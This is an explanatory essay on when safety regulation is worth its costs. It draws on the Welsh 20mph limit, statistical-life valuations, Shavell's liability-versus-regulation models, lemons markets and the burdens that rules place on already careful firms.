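# Safety Rules and Badly Behaving Actors: When Regulation Is Worth Its Costs

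## What safety rules are, and who obeys them

A safety rule is a legal requirement to take a precaution, or to report on precautions, before any harm has occurred. Examples include speed limits and laws that require guards on factory machines, limit power station emissions, make drug companies run trials before they sell a medicine or, more recently, require AI companies to publish how they manage the risks of their models. Regulation is a broader term. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* defines it as rules on the conduct of people and firms that the government backs with penalties, so it also covers mergers and fishing quotas.

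Many safety rules require things that careful people and firms would do anyway. These rules can change only the behavior of careless people and firms, who are also the most likely to break them. Economists, lawyers and regulators have long disagreed about whether such rules are worth their costs.

### A speed limit in Wales

In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on "restricted roads", mostly built-up streets, from 30mph to 20mph. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* shows that on main through roads, 22.6% of vehicles were already travelling at or below 24mph in summer 2023, before the change. Two years later the share was 51.5%. Over the same period, the share travelling at 30mph or more fell from 36.1% to 17.3%.

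A 20mph speed limit can prevent injuries only by slowing drivers who would otherwise have gone faster. A driver who would have done 20mph anyway is no less dangerous to a child crossing the road after the new signs go up. The limit can also reduce the danger from drivers who still break it, since a car that used to pass at 35mph and now passes at 27mph is less of a threat than it was.

Five of the monitored sites, all around Wrexham, went back to 30mph in 2025. The share of vehicles there travelling at 24mph or less fell from 49.9% in July, under the 20mph limit, to 22.7% in September, under the 30mph limit. That was still higher than the 10.3% recorded at those sites in summer 2023, before the 20mph limit came in. The drop is about as large as the rise across the whole sample after the original change, but Transport for Wales warns against generalising from two weeks of data at five sites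 and says its main figures do not represent every 20mph road.

The share of drivers who must slow down depends on where the authorities set the limit. TxDOT's *Statistical Rationale*, from the Texas transportation department, describes a traditional method in which engineers measure the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below, and assume that anyone faster is exceeding a safe and reasonable speed. A limit set there requires only the fastest 15% to slow down. The Welsh limit required roughly three quarters of the traffic to do so, which means a driver whose speed counts as careful under the Texas method can count as careless under the Welsh limit. These shares don't show which limit is right. ITE's *Setting Speed Limits*, guidance from a professional body for transport engineers, cautions that the 85th-percentile speed describes how people already drive and does not establish what speed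 suits the road.

### Baselines, costs and the value of a life

To assess what a rule achieves, an analyst needs a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that this baseline may differ a good deal from conditions just before the rule. Traffic, technology and habits change even without a new rule.

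The estimated effect of Wales's default 20mph limit depends on which country is used for comparison. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that collisions causing injury on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 22.5% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024. On comparable roads in England, which has no such default limit, they fell by 4.7%. If Welsh roads would otherwise have followed English ones, the limit accounts for about 18 percentage points of the fall. If they would have followed Scottish ones, where collisions rose by 1.5%, the effect is 24 points. Both estimates are provisional, because a robust assessment needs at least three years of collision data and the final official evaluation is not due until 2029.

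The benefit of a rule has to be weighed against its compliance cost, which is the burden of obeying it in precautions, paperwork and delay. For Welsh drivers the burden is mostly delay. Average speed on the monitored roads fell from 28.5 to 25.2mph, which adds about 17 seconds to each mile. For firms much of the cost is staff time, and agencies have standard ways to put a dollar value on it. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets out those used by the US Department of Health and Human Services. If a rule makes a company draft legal documents, the analyst takes a lawyer's median wage of $74.58 an hour, doubles it to allow for benefits and overheads, and multiplies by the hours. The department values people's own unpaid time at $20.27 an hour. At that rate the Welsh delay would cost a driver a little under ten cents a mile.

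A rule's net benefit is the value of the harm it prevents, minus all the rule's costs. The costs include any new harm the rule causes, as when equipment that removes a pollutant from a factory's smoke puts it into a river instead.

To compare a rule's costs with the deaths it prevents, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who are each asked what they would pay for a cut in their risk of dying that would mean, on average, one fewer death in the group over the next year. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million to prevent that one death, and this total is the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US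 Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures in effect since March 2026, puts the value at $14.2 million in 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. Kearsley gives a central figure of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which is wide enough that the choice of value can easily determine whether a rule looks worthwhile.

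Economists have also used speed limits to estimate the value of a statistical life, and got a much lower figure. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, reasoned that a state that raised its limit must have valued the hours its drivers saved more than the lives lost. Speeds rose by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%, and drivers gained some 125,000 hours for each additional death. At average wages those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or around $3 million today, and the economists treat this as an upper bound on the value of a statistical life. The estimate is rough, with a sampling error of perhaps a third, and it reflects the choices of state governments, which may differ from what drivers would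 have paid for safety. The gap matters because an analyst who applied today's official values to the same trade would weigh about $2.5 million of time against a $14 million life and advise keeping the lower limit.

Agencies do not always use the figure, either. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the EPA was ending its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of health gains when it sets air pollution limits. If an analysis puts a dollar value on a rule's costs but not on its health benefits, a rule meant mainly to prevent deaths will look like a loss.

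### Careful actors, persuadable actors and evaders

The people and firms a rule covers fall into groups based on what they would do without the rule and what they do under it. Careful actors would take the required precaution without the rule. Careless actors would take less, though the word doesn't imply bad character, as the Texas and Welsh limits show. Some careless actors are persuadable, meaning they comply once the rule exists and the authorities enforce it to a realistic degree. The rest are evaders, who don't comply even then. Not everyone fits neatly into these groups. For example, a driver who slows from 35mph to 27mph falls between the persuadable and the evaders.

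The best-known estimate of how large these groups are is attributed to Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. In the usual version, 20% of those a regulation covers will obey it automatically, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as they believe the 5% will be caught and punished. Scholars and officials in at least half a dozen countries have repeated it. They generally take it to describe businesses, and they draw the comforting conclusion that punishing a few offenders will keep everyone else in line.

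Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, quoted the 20/5/75 split himself in *Building Better Compliance* (2022), then went back to the memoir it came from. In *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism* (2024), he recounts that Bowles was writing about private motorists and how the public responded to a wartime government ban on "pleasure driving", meant to save fuel. Bowles judged that "perhaps 2 or 3 percent" of people were "inherently dishonest" and that about 20% would obey the law whatever others did. The other 75% or so, he thought, wanted to be honest but were determined not to be suckers.

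So the usual quotation roughly doubles the share of determined violators and applies the claim to firms instead of people. It also omits the lesson Bowles took from the ban, which was "to avoid unenforceable laws", since a police officer could hardly tell a leisurely outing from a trip to visit a sick relative. His percentages were one official's impressions of wartime Americans, not the result of systematic research. They have since changed further. Coglianese (2023), in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration litigator who told an industry audience in 2013 that Bowles would put the split at 20% who always comply, 20% who never do and 60% who wait to see what happens to the violators.

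Part of the idea still holds after the correction, because people and firms do differ in how readily they obey. Bowles's remark about suckers suggests that the persuadable group can shrink if its members see others getting away with violations. But Coglianese thinks it unrealistic to suppose that 75% of the firms in any industry are ready to comply on those terms, and measured violation rates in some fields are far above 5%. Some evaders act openly. Coglianese points to the early Uber, a company said to have built its strategy around testing legal limits, and to the term "regulatory entrepreneurship", which other law professors use for firms that press ahead and hope the authorities do not intervene.

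How a rule is designed also affects which group people fall into. Cynthia Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office for eight years, gives the example of leaded petrol. The agency regulated the size of pump nozzles and car fuel inlets so that the large leaded nozzle would not fit into a car built for unleaded fuel. Motorists who might have ignored a sign on the pump complied without an inspector present. Any estimate of how many evaders an industry contains therefore applies only to a particular rule, enforced in a particular way.

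### Two questions that people confuse

People often object that good people do not need safety rules and that bad people will not follow them. These are two separate objections, and neither covers actors who could be persuaded to comply.

One question is whether a rule is worth having if only careless actors need it, since careful actors may still have to fill in its forms even though it does not improve their conduct. The other is whether a rule is worth having if some careless actors will break it, since the rule then prevents less harm without necessarily reducing the burden on everyone else.

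A rule that is hard to break can still be redundant for many people. Hardly anyone could break the rule on petrol nozzles, but plenty of drivers would have bought unleaded petrol for their unleaded cars without it. The ban on pleasure driving had the opposite problem. It required a real change from nearly everybody, since most motorists had presumably made some trips for pleasure before the war, but the police could not enforce it. The Welsh speed limit had both problems to some degree. More than a fifth of vehicles were already slow before it came in, and almost half were still above 24mph two years afterwards.

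Official analyses can obscure who obeys the rules. According to the EPA guidelines, analysts commonly assume in their baseline that everyone fully complies with existing rules, even where compliance is incomplete. The guidelines also allow a separate calculation that assumes less compliance. A 2023 revision of the White House's general guidance, since withdrawn, cautioned agencies against assuming full compliance where the evidence suggested otherwise.

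Defenders of rules aimed at careless actors say it is no objection that these rules don't change how careful actors behave, because nobody expected them to. They think a rule should be judged by how much harm it stops persuadable actors from doing, and that evasion is a reason to enforce it better. They also argue that markets do not solve problems such as pollution and unsafe working conditions on their own, which is how Brookings summarises the general case for regulation.

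Critics argue that everyone who obeys a safety rule bears its costs, including the many who were never a danger, while the benefit comes only from the careless actors whose behavior it changes. If that group is small, they say, the costs can exceed the benefit. They also argue that a rule can slow innovation, or cause harm by giving an advantage to those who ignore it.

Giles and Coglianese hold that regulators, while still writing a rule, should ask how many people will comply with it. Coglianese argues that a rule people will readily obey may be a better choice than one that promises a larger net benefit in theory.

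## The case for rules aimed at careless actors

The argument for safety rules aimed at careless actors has four premises:

1. Careless actors harm other people.
2. Markets and lawsuits do not prevent enough of that harm.
3. A safety rule changes the conduct of enough careless actors to prevent some of what remains.
4. The harm the rule prevents is worth more than everything the rule costs.

The fourth premise, that the rule has a positive net benefit, is nearly the conclusion itself. The other premises explain how a rule could produce that benefit. If careless actors harm nobody, or markets and lawsuits already stop them, or the rule doesn't change how any of them behave, then it prevents no harm and isn't worth any cost.

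Economic theory can test the first two premises in general terms. The other two require evidence, such as how many drivers will slow down for a new sign or how long a form takes to fill in, because these facts differ from rule to rule and can't be worked out from a model.

### Who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the standard example in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016). A factory owner who bears only a small fraction of the damage from the factory's pollution spends too little on controlling it and may also produce too much. Many law and economics scholars think that correcting such market failures is the main legitimate reason to regulate, perhaps the only one. Logue adds that people misjudge risks because they are short-sighted, bad with numbers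 and too optimistic, so they can endanger others without meaning to.

Some careless actors may do little harm, since a rule may require more precaution than their situation calls for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each person or firm is and has to set one standard for all of them. His numerical example has parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, in equal numbers at every level. The best single standard makes each of them spend $86.12 on precautions. Those who could cause less than $55,000 of harm then spend more than their risk justifies, and those who could cause more spend too little.

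The premise also covers only harm to others. Someone who wants to protect people from their own choices needs a further argument, such as that people misjudge the danger. Customers fall in between, because somebody else controls the risk they bear, but they chose to buy the product. The market may therefore give them some protection that a passer-by would not have.

### What the threat of a lawsuit can do

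People who cause accidents may have to pay for them, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a safety rule. Courts apply two main standards. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause. Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have.

In the simplest case, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that strict liability and negligence both lead injurers to take the level of care that is best for society. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, so they add precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Under negligence, they take the care the court expects because that is cheaper than paying for accidents. A safety rule would then add costs without preventing any more harm.

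The case for safety rules depends on how far real lawsuits fall short of this. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published as a journal article in 1984) compares lawsuits with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits often have an advantage over safety rules because the person creating a risk knows more about it than a regulator does. A homeowner cutting down a tree knows better than any agency how likely it is to hit the neighbor's garage, and the threat of a lawsuit leaves the decision with the homeowner. Lawsuits lose this advantage when everyone knows the danger, as with speeding past a school. Rules can have the advantage when judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency is more likely to have.

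Shavell extended his numerical example to cover this last case. Only the regulator now knows the size of one part of the possible harm, and injurers assume it is the average, $10,000. (He supposes that the information is too technical for the regulator to tell them.) If that part is actually $20,000, the threat of lawsuits leaves people too careless, and the best policy adds a rule that makes everyone spend at least $81 on care. If it is actually zero, people are already more careful than they need to be, and the best policy has no rule.

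### A firm that cannot pay

An injurer who can't pay for the harm they cause is judgment-proof, and has less to fear from a lawsuit than someone who could pay in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage just like one that does $30,000, because they would lose everything in either case.

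In Shavell's 1983 model, an injurer chooses the amount of care that minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm, y is the injurer's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The total cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The two expressions match only if victims always sue and the injurer can pay in full.

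Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. If the firm takes no precautions, the chance of the accident is 1% a year. Each $1 million it spends per year on precautions halves the remaining chance, and the victims always sue.

| Safety spending per year | Chance of accident per year | Expected harm per year | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm |
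|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $10 million | $10 million | $0.10 million |
| $1 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $6 million | $1.05 million |
| $2 million | 0.25% | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $2.03 million |
| $3 million | 0.125% | $1.25 million | $4.25 million | $3.01 million |
| $4 million | 0.0625% | $0.63 million | $4.63 million | $4.01 million |

Society would be best off if the firm spent $3 million a year on precautions, but the firm's own best choice is to spend nothing. The first $1 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50,000, because it can never lose more than its $10 million. Its incentive to take care is a hundredth of what it should be. It takes no precautions at all, rather than a hundredth of the right amount, because even the most effective one would cost the firm twenty times what the firm would save.

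Under strict liability, a firm would need $200 million in assets before the first $1 million of precautions paid for itself, and $800 million before the third million did. The negligence rule works better, as Shavell found, because a firm that takes enough care avoids liability altogether. If courts expected $3 million a year of precautions, a firm with a little over $400 million in assets would take them. A firm with $10 million would not take them under either rule.

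The firm may also stay in business when it shouldn't. Suppose its plant is worth $2 million a year to its owners and customters together. Even with the best precautions, running it costs society $4.25 million a year in safety spending and expected harm, so society would be better off if it closed. But the owners will keep it open if they receive most of that $2 million, because accidents cost them only $100,000 a year on average. Shavell's own example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

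A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance that could close the gap. For Shavell's person with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses they would never have had to pay. For the firm with $10 million, the share would be 99%.

Governments can require people to buy insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start an activity. Shavell (2005), in a separate article, cites examples from driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. These requirements are a real alternative to safety rules, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will want its customers to take precautions. But the insurer has to be able to check those precautions. It can easily confirm that a firm has installed a safety device, but it will struggle to tell how well a power company trains its reactor operators. In that case, insurance can make the company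 less careful, since someone else now pays for its accidents.

Some companies become judgment-proof on purpose. The economists Che and Spier, who study how firms use debt to do this, begin with New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Many of the victims were bystanders on the sidewalk who won in court but could not collect the money. The example shows that the problem extends well beyond nuclear plants, though the figures don't establish that cab companies with few assets were more dangerous than others.

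### Victims who never sue

The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell gives several reasons they might not. The harm may be hard to trace, as when a person's lung cancer could have come from their workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. It may appear decades later. Or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim would find a case worth bringing.

Even victims who sue can lose, because courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. Suppose pollution from a factory raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130. The chance that the factory caused any particular patient's cancer is only 23%, so every patient loses and the factory pays nothing for the 30 cancers it caused. Shavell notes in his 2005 survey that some courts have avoided this by making defendants pay in proportion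 to the probability that they caused the harm.

Economists long treated injurers who can't pay and injurers who escape being sued as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for separating them. The two problems need different remedies. If victims sue only half the time, courts could restore the injurer's incentive to take care by doubling the damages, but this wouldn't change the incentive of a firm that already can't pay.

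### What it costs to run each system

Lawsuits cost less to administer than regulation. Agencies have to check on firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts get involved only after someone is harmed. If 1,000 plants each have a 0.125% chance of an accident every year, an agency that inspects them annually makes 1,000 visits, while courts would handle one or two accidents. Shavell (2012) shows that the negligence rule is cheaper to enforce for this reason, and suggests that courts can therefore examine behavior in more detail than inspectors do.

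Shavell thinks actual law broadly fits his four factors. Courts handle most everyday accidents, where the people involved know the risks, can usually pay and are easy to identify. Regulators do more about health and environmental hazards, which can bankrupt the firms responsible and are often hard to trace. He is tentative about this because interest groups also influence which activities governments regulate.

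A society can use both systems at once, and in Shavell's numerical example it usually should. The less effective lawsuits are, the stricter the rule that should go with them:

| Injurer's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better system if only one is available | Best standard alongside lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

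At $70, the rule affects only parties who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits already makes everyone else spend more than $70. The rule doesn't affect the more dangerous parties because Shavell assumes that all parties have the same assets and the same chance of being sued. In practice both vary, and a rule can do the most good with those who could cause great harm but have little money or are hard to trace.

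Logue also denies that either system is better in general and thinks many situations call for some of each. Lawmakers face the same choice with new technologies, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists it first among the factors that should shape AI laws. The premise that lawsuits leave too much harm is strongest for disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them and for slow, scattered harm that nobody can trace. It is weak where injurers can pay and victims can find them.

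### What buyers cannot see

Markets give firms a direct reason to protect customers, who will pay less for a product they believe is dangerous, but not to protect strangers. A driver shopping for cheap brakes doesn't bear the risk to pedestrians, and describing that risk on the packaging wouldn't change this.

Suppose a water heater costs $200 to make and has a 1% chance of bursting and doing $10,000 of damage to the buyer's home. A valve that costs $10 cuts the chance to 0.1%. Counting the expected damage, the heater without the valve costs its buyer $300 and the one with the valve costs $220. If buyers can tell the two apart, they will choose the safer one, and manufacturers will fit the valve without any rule or lawsuit.

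Suppose buyers know how often heaters burst on average but can't tell which ones have the valve. The careful manufacturer has to charge $210, while the careless one charges $200 for what looks like the same heater. Buyers choose the cheaper one, so the careful manufacturer must drop the valve or lose its customers. Buyers end up with heaters that really cost them $300. Shavell finds that in competitive markets generally, no firm will pay for precautions if buyers can't observe how safe each firm's product is and firms aren't liable for accidents.

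A rule that requires the valve leaves each buyer $80 better off. It also helps the manufacturer that wanted to fit the valve, because its rivals can no longer undercut it by leaving the valve out. Careful firms sometimes lobby for safety rules for this reason, though that doesn't show that the rules treat them fairly. The example also shows that some firms are careless only because of competition and would take the precaution if their rivals did too.

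George Akerlof described a related problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which examines markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, and a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But if the going price is $10,000, the average car on sale is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $10,000. If the price drops to $6,000, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw them. The average car still on sale is now worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $6,000 either. The same thing happens at any price, and the market collapses.

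Shavell's manufacturers choose how safe to make their products, while the quality of Akerlof's cars is already fixed and the owners of good ones withdraw from the market. The results are similar because in both cases sellers of better goods can't get a price that reflects their quality. Akerlof also discusses institutions that help real markets deal with this problem, including guarantees and brand names.

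Hayne Leland found in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) that a legal minimum for quality would make people better off in a number of cases, though it usually isn't the ideal solution. The used-car example shows how it can work. Suppose the law bans the sale of cars worth less than $4,000 to their owners. The remaining cars are worth an average of $7,000 to their owners and $10,500 to buyers. Buyers will now pay $10,000, which is enough for every remaining owner to sell, so the best cars return to the market.

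A minimum standard does less good when the market has not collapsed, because it may stop some people from buying the cheap, basic product they want. Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high. Established sellers profit when a tough standard keeps competitors out, so support from careful firms is weak evidence that a rule is good.

Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, tested Leland's conclusions with another model. He confirmed that the lemons problem is general when buyers can't judge quality, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. He concluded that a lemons problem alone does not justify a minimum standard.

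Governments can also certify good products without banning the others. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing. In the heater example, a trustworthy label would let buyers identify heaters with the valve, and anyone willing to take the risk could still buy one without it. Certification is much less useful when a product endangers strangers, because buyers have little reason to pay more to protect them.

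### "Those who need the law will not obey it"

The best-known version of this objection is a slogan from the American debate over gun control: "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." The same reasoning applies to any safety rule. The argument is that law-abiding people were never a danger and lawbreakers will ignore the new rule too, so it burdens harmless people without stopping dangerous ones.

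Taken literally, the slogan is true of any complete ban, because anyone who keeps a gun becomes an outlaw. That doesn't show how many people would keep one or how much harm they would do.

The objection holds only if no actors can be persuaded. The response to the Welsh speed limit suggests that persuadable actors are common in at least some settings.

A gun ban burdens owners who would never have misused a gun, many of whom value their guns for self-defense, whereas a law against murder takes nothing from people who would never kill anyone. This difference weakens the reply that the slogan would also count against murder laws, since murderers ignore those too. Because a safety rule burdens people who were no danger, it has to change the behavior of enough other people to make up for that burden.

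A rule can still be worthwhile if some people disobey it. Shavell says in a footnote that his analysis would not change in any essential way if some parties escaped the standard. That is reasonable if those parties are much like the others. If a quarter of firms ignore a rule and are no more dangerous than the rest, the rule's benefit falls by about a quarter, but so do its compliance costs.

The objection is much harder to answer if evaders cause most of the harm. Suppose the careless firms in an industry do $100 million of harm a year, and three-quarters of them will obey a new rule. The rule costs $20 million a year and prevents 80% of the harm done by those that obey. If all the careless firms are equally dangerous, the ones that obey were doing $75 million of harm, so the rule prevents $60 million and has a net benefit of $40 million a year. But if the evaders were doing $90 million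 of the harm, the rule prevents only $8 million and has a net cost of $12 million a year. The same number of firms obey in both cases, but the net benefit depends on how much of the harm those firms were causing.

There are two reasons to expect evaders to be more dangerous than average. People who don't care about the safety of others may not care much about the law either. Having little to lose can also make someone both careless and disobedient. A firm with $10 million in assets ignores the threat of a $1 billion lawsuit, and it would ignore a $1 billion fine for the same reason.

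However, an agency can act before an accident, so it can influence firms that lawsuits can't. It only has to make breaking the rule more expensive than the $3 million a year that the precautions cost. If the firm would lose its whole $10 million when caught, about a 30% chance of being caught each year would be enough. If inspections are too infrequent to create that risk, the firm does better by breaking the rule and becomes an evader. Whether agencies inspect often enough in practice, and whether firms respond, has to be judged from the evidence on enforcement. An agency that can refuse a license or shut down a plant does not have to rely on fines.

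A rule can also limit what evaders do by binding the people who supply them. The rule on petrol nozzles did this with motorists who would have ignored a sign. A ban on selling guns would apply to shops as well as to their customers. Its effect would depend on how many people who would misuse a gun currently buy from sellers who would obey the ban, and on how easily those buyers could find another seller.

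## The burden on actors who were already careful

Like a gun ban, most safety rules burden some people who were never going to cause harm, however well they work on everyone else.

### Why rules cover harmless cases

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why lawmakers can't avoid burdening some people who were already careful. A rule is a generalisation about a class of cases. Lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive might set a minimum age of sixteen, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds don't. The age limit is over-inclusive because it covers people who would have done no harm, and under-inclusive because it misses others who will do harm. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), which summarises his account, Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may work badly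 in a case its drafters didn't foresee.

For Schauer, a generalisation is a rule only if people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. A waiter who treats "No dogs allowed" as shorthand for "no nuisances" will admit a well-behaved guide dog and turn away a pig. This waiter decides each case on its merits, so the sign is only a rule of thumb for him. As the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew notes in a review of Schauer's book, he doesn't consider over-inclusive rules defective, though a bad result raises the question of whether to revise them.

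Schauer values such rules largely as a way of allocating power, because they settle who may change a policy and who must apply it. He argues that even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, that wouldn't mean it should be allowed to. Rules can also prevent some mistakes by officials. An examiner with the power to license any mature fifteen-year-old would also license some immature ones. Schauer compares the errors that come from applying a rule faithfully with the errors officials would make if they could depart from it, considering both how frequent and how harmful they are.

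Suppose an industry has 80 careful firms and 20 careless ones. A rule costs each firm $10,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of harm at each careless firm. If the rule applies to every firm, it costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm, and careful firms pay four-fifths of the cost. Now suppose inspectors can exempt any firm they judge to be careful, and they judge 75% of each group correctly. They exempt 60 careful firms and, by mistake, 5 careless ones. The rule then costs $350,000 and prevents $1.5 million of harm, so its net benefit rises from $1 million to $1.15 million. But if the inspectors judge only 60% of each group correctly, the net benefit falls to $760,000.

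In this example, inspectors need to be right about 70% of the time for exemptions to be worthwhile, even if their judgments cost nothing. If each careless firm did $1 million of harm instead, inspectors would need to be right about 96% of the time. So a regulator that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to accept some over-inclusion, and should accept more when the harm is severe. Schauer doesn't think the comparison always favors rules, and he has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials get things wrong.

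### Rules written for the worst firms

A careful firm that already takes the required precaution pays only to prove that it complies. A factory that protects its workers just as well by another method must also pay for the required precaution, even though this makes nobody safer.

The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that requirements of this sort are a serious and widespread problem. They interviewed business executives, agency officials and field inspectors. Although they thought direct regulation worked much better than lawsuits or compulsory disclosure, they complained that agencies write rules with the worst firms in mind and that inspectors then enforce them to the letter everywhere. They blamed the inspectors' caution more than their zeal, since an official who follows the rulebook stays out of trouble. They also described a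 "ratchet effect", in which agencies find it much easier to add rules than to remove them.

Congress wanted the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, to issue standards quickly. According to an article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, OSHA took most of them from documents that industry committees had written for voluntary use, and replaced the advisory wording with commands. Firms then had to follow even the provisions that made no sense in their own workshops, which they had previously been free to ignore.

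Later in the 1970s, after a hard fight in Congress, OSHA deleted about 1,000 of these provisions. Another Cato Institute article lists some of them, including requirements for split toilet seats and for coat hooks on lavatory doors, and a limit on the number of knotholes in a wooden ladder. The knothole limit was presumably meant to keep ladders from breaking, but the number of knotholes is a crude measure of a ladder's strength. The deletions suggest that enough political pressure can reverse the buildup of rules.

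Bardach and Kagan thought that legalistic enforcement discourages responsible behavior and makes firms resist. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe how this could happen in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite's fieldwork found managers who took care without any legal threat. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a developing country that had effectively no drug regulation. Nursing home managers often agreed to expensive improvements even though their inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a strategy based mostly on punishment weakens this goodwill. Firms learn to look for loopholes, and the government closes them with more specific rules that also apply to firms that never used the loopholes.

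If careful managers respond to regulation by doing only what it requires, the public loses the precautions those managers used to take voluntarily, and this loss could be much larger than the cost of the paperwork.

The evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Executives have an obvious incentive to complain about inspectors, and interviews can't establish how common unreasonable rules are. In a 1983 review, Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution praised the book but wanted more data on how widespread the problem was. He also suggested that some apparent unreasonableness might be an inevitable and perhaps necessary part of pursuing social goals.

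### Why should careful actors pay?

One objection to safety rules is that they are unfair to careful firms. It rests on the principle that people should pay for the harm they cause or the risks they impose on others. A careful firm would have done no more harm without the rule, but it has to help pay for restraining firms that would have. Supporters of regulation use the same principle to argue that factory owners should pay for their pollution. Showing that a rule prevents far more harm than it costs doesn't answer the objection, which is about who pays.

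Rules can benefit careful actors by restraining others. A careful driver is safer when other drivers slow down, and once safety valves are required on water heaters, a manufacturer that wants to fit them no longer loses sales to rivals that leave them out. But many rules mainly protect other people. A factory that already keeps its waste out of the river gains little when the factory next door has to do the same, because most of the benefit goes to people downstream. Some careful firms even lose, because a rule that makes every heater safe removes the advantage of a company whose heaters customers already trusted. The gains also depend on enforcement, since a careful firm whose rivals ignore the rule pays for the paperwork and is still undercut.

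Another reply is that regulators can't identify careful actors in advance. This explains why the government can't exempt them, but not why they should pay instead of taxpayers. The government could refund the cost of the paperwork, though it would have to refund careless firms as well. The reply also gets weaker as an agency learns about a firm, for example through ten clean inspections. The firm may still become careless under new managers, but the agency could choose to take its record into account.

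The third common reply is that the burden is small, which is often true of a single rule. If a rule takes 40 hours of a lawyer's time, the US health department's standard values put the cost at about $6,000. That is $6 per employee for a company with 1,000 employees, but about $1,200 per employee for a company with five. The Mercatus Center, a research centre often critical of regulation, argues that compliance costs fall disproportionately on small businesses for similar reasons, and that agencies often write rules around large companies' procedures. Small costs also add up when agencies keep adding rules and seldom remove any. And a small burden can still be unfair, even if it is easier to tolerate.

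The objection is weak against an ordinary speed limit. A driver who already kept below it loses no time, fills in no forms and gets safer roads. The objection is much stronger against an expensive reporting requirement that protects strangers, when the regulator already has good records on each firm. Regulators have tried several ways of reducing the burden in such cases.

### Persuasion before punishment

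Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators adjust their enforcement to each firm's behavior, an approach they call responsive regulation. An inspector who finds a problem starts with persuasion. If the firm doesn't respond, the agency moves to warnings, then fines, and eventually prosecution or the loss of a license. It eases off when the firm cooperates. They picture these measures as a pyramid, with the gentlest at the wide base because the agency should use them most often.

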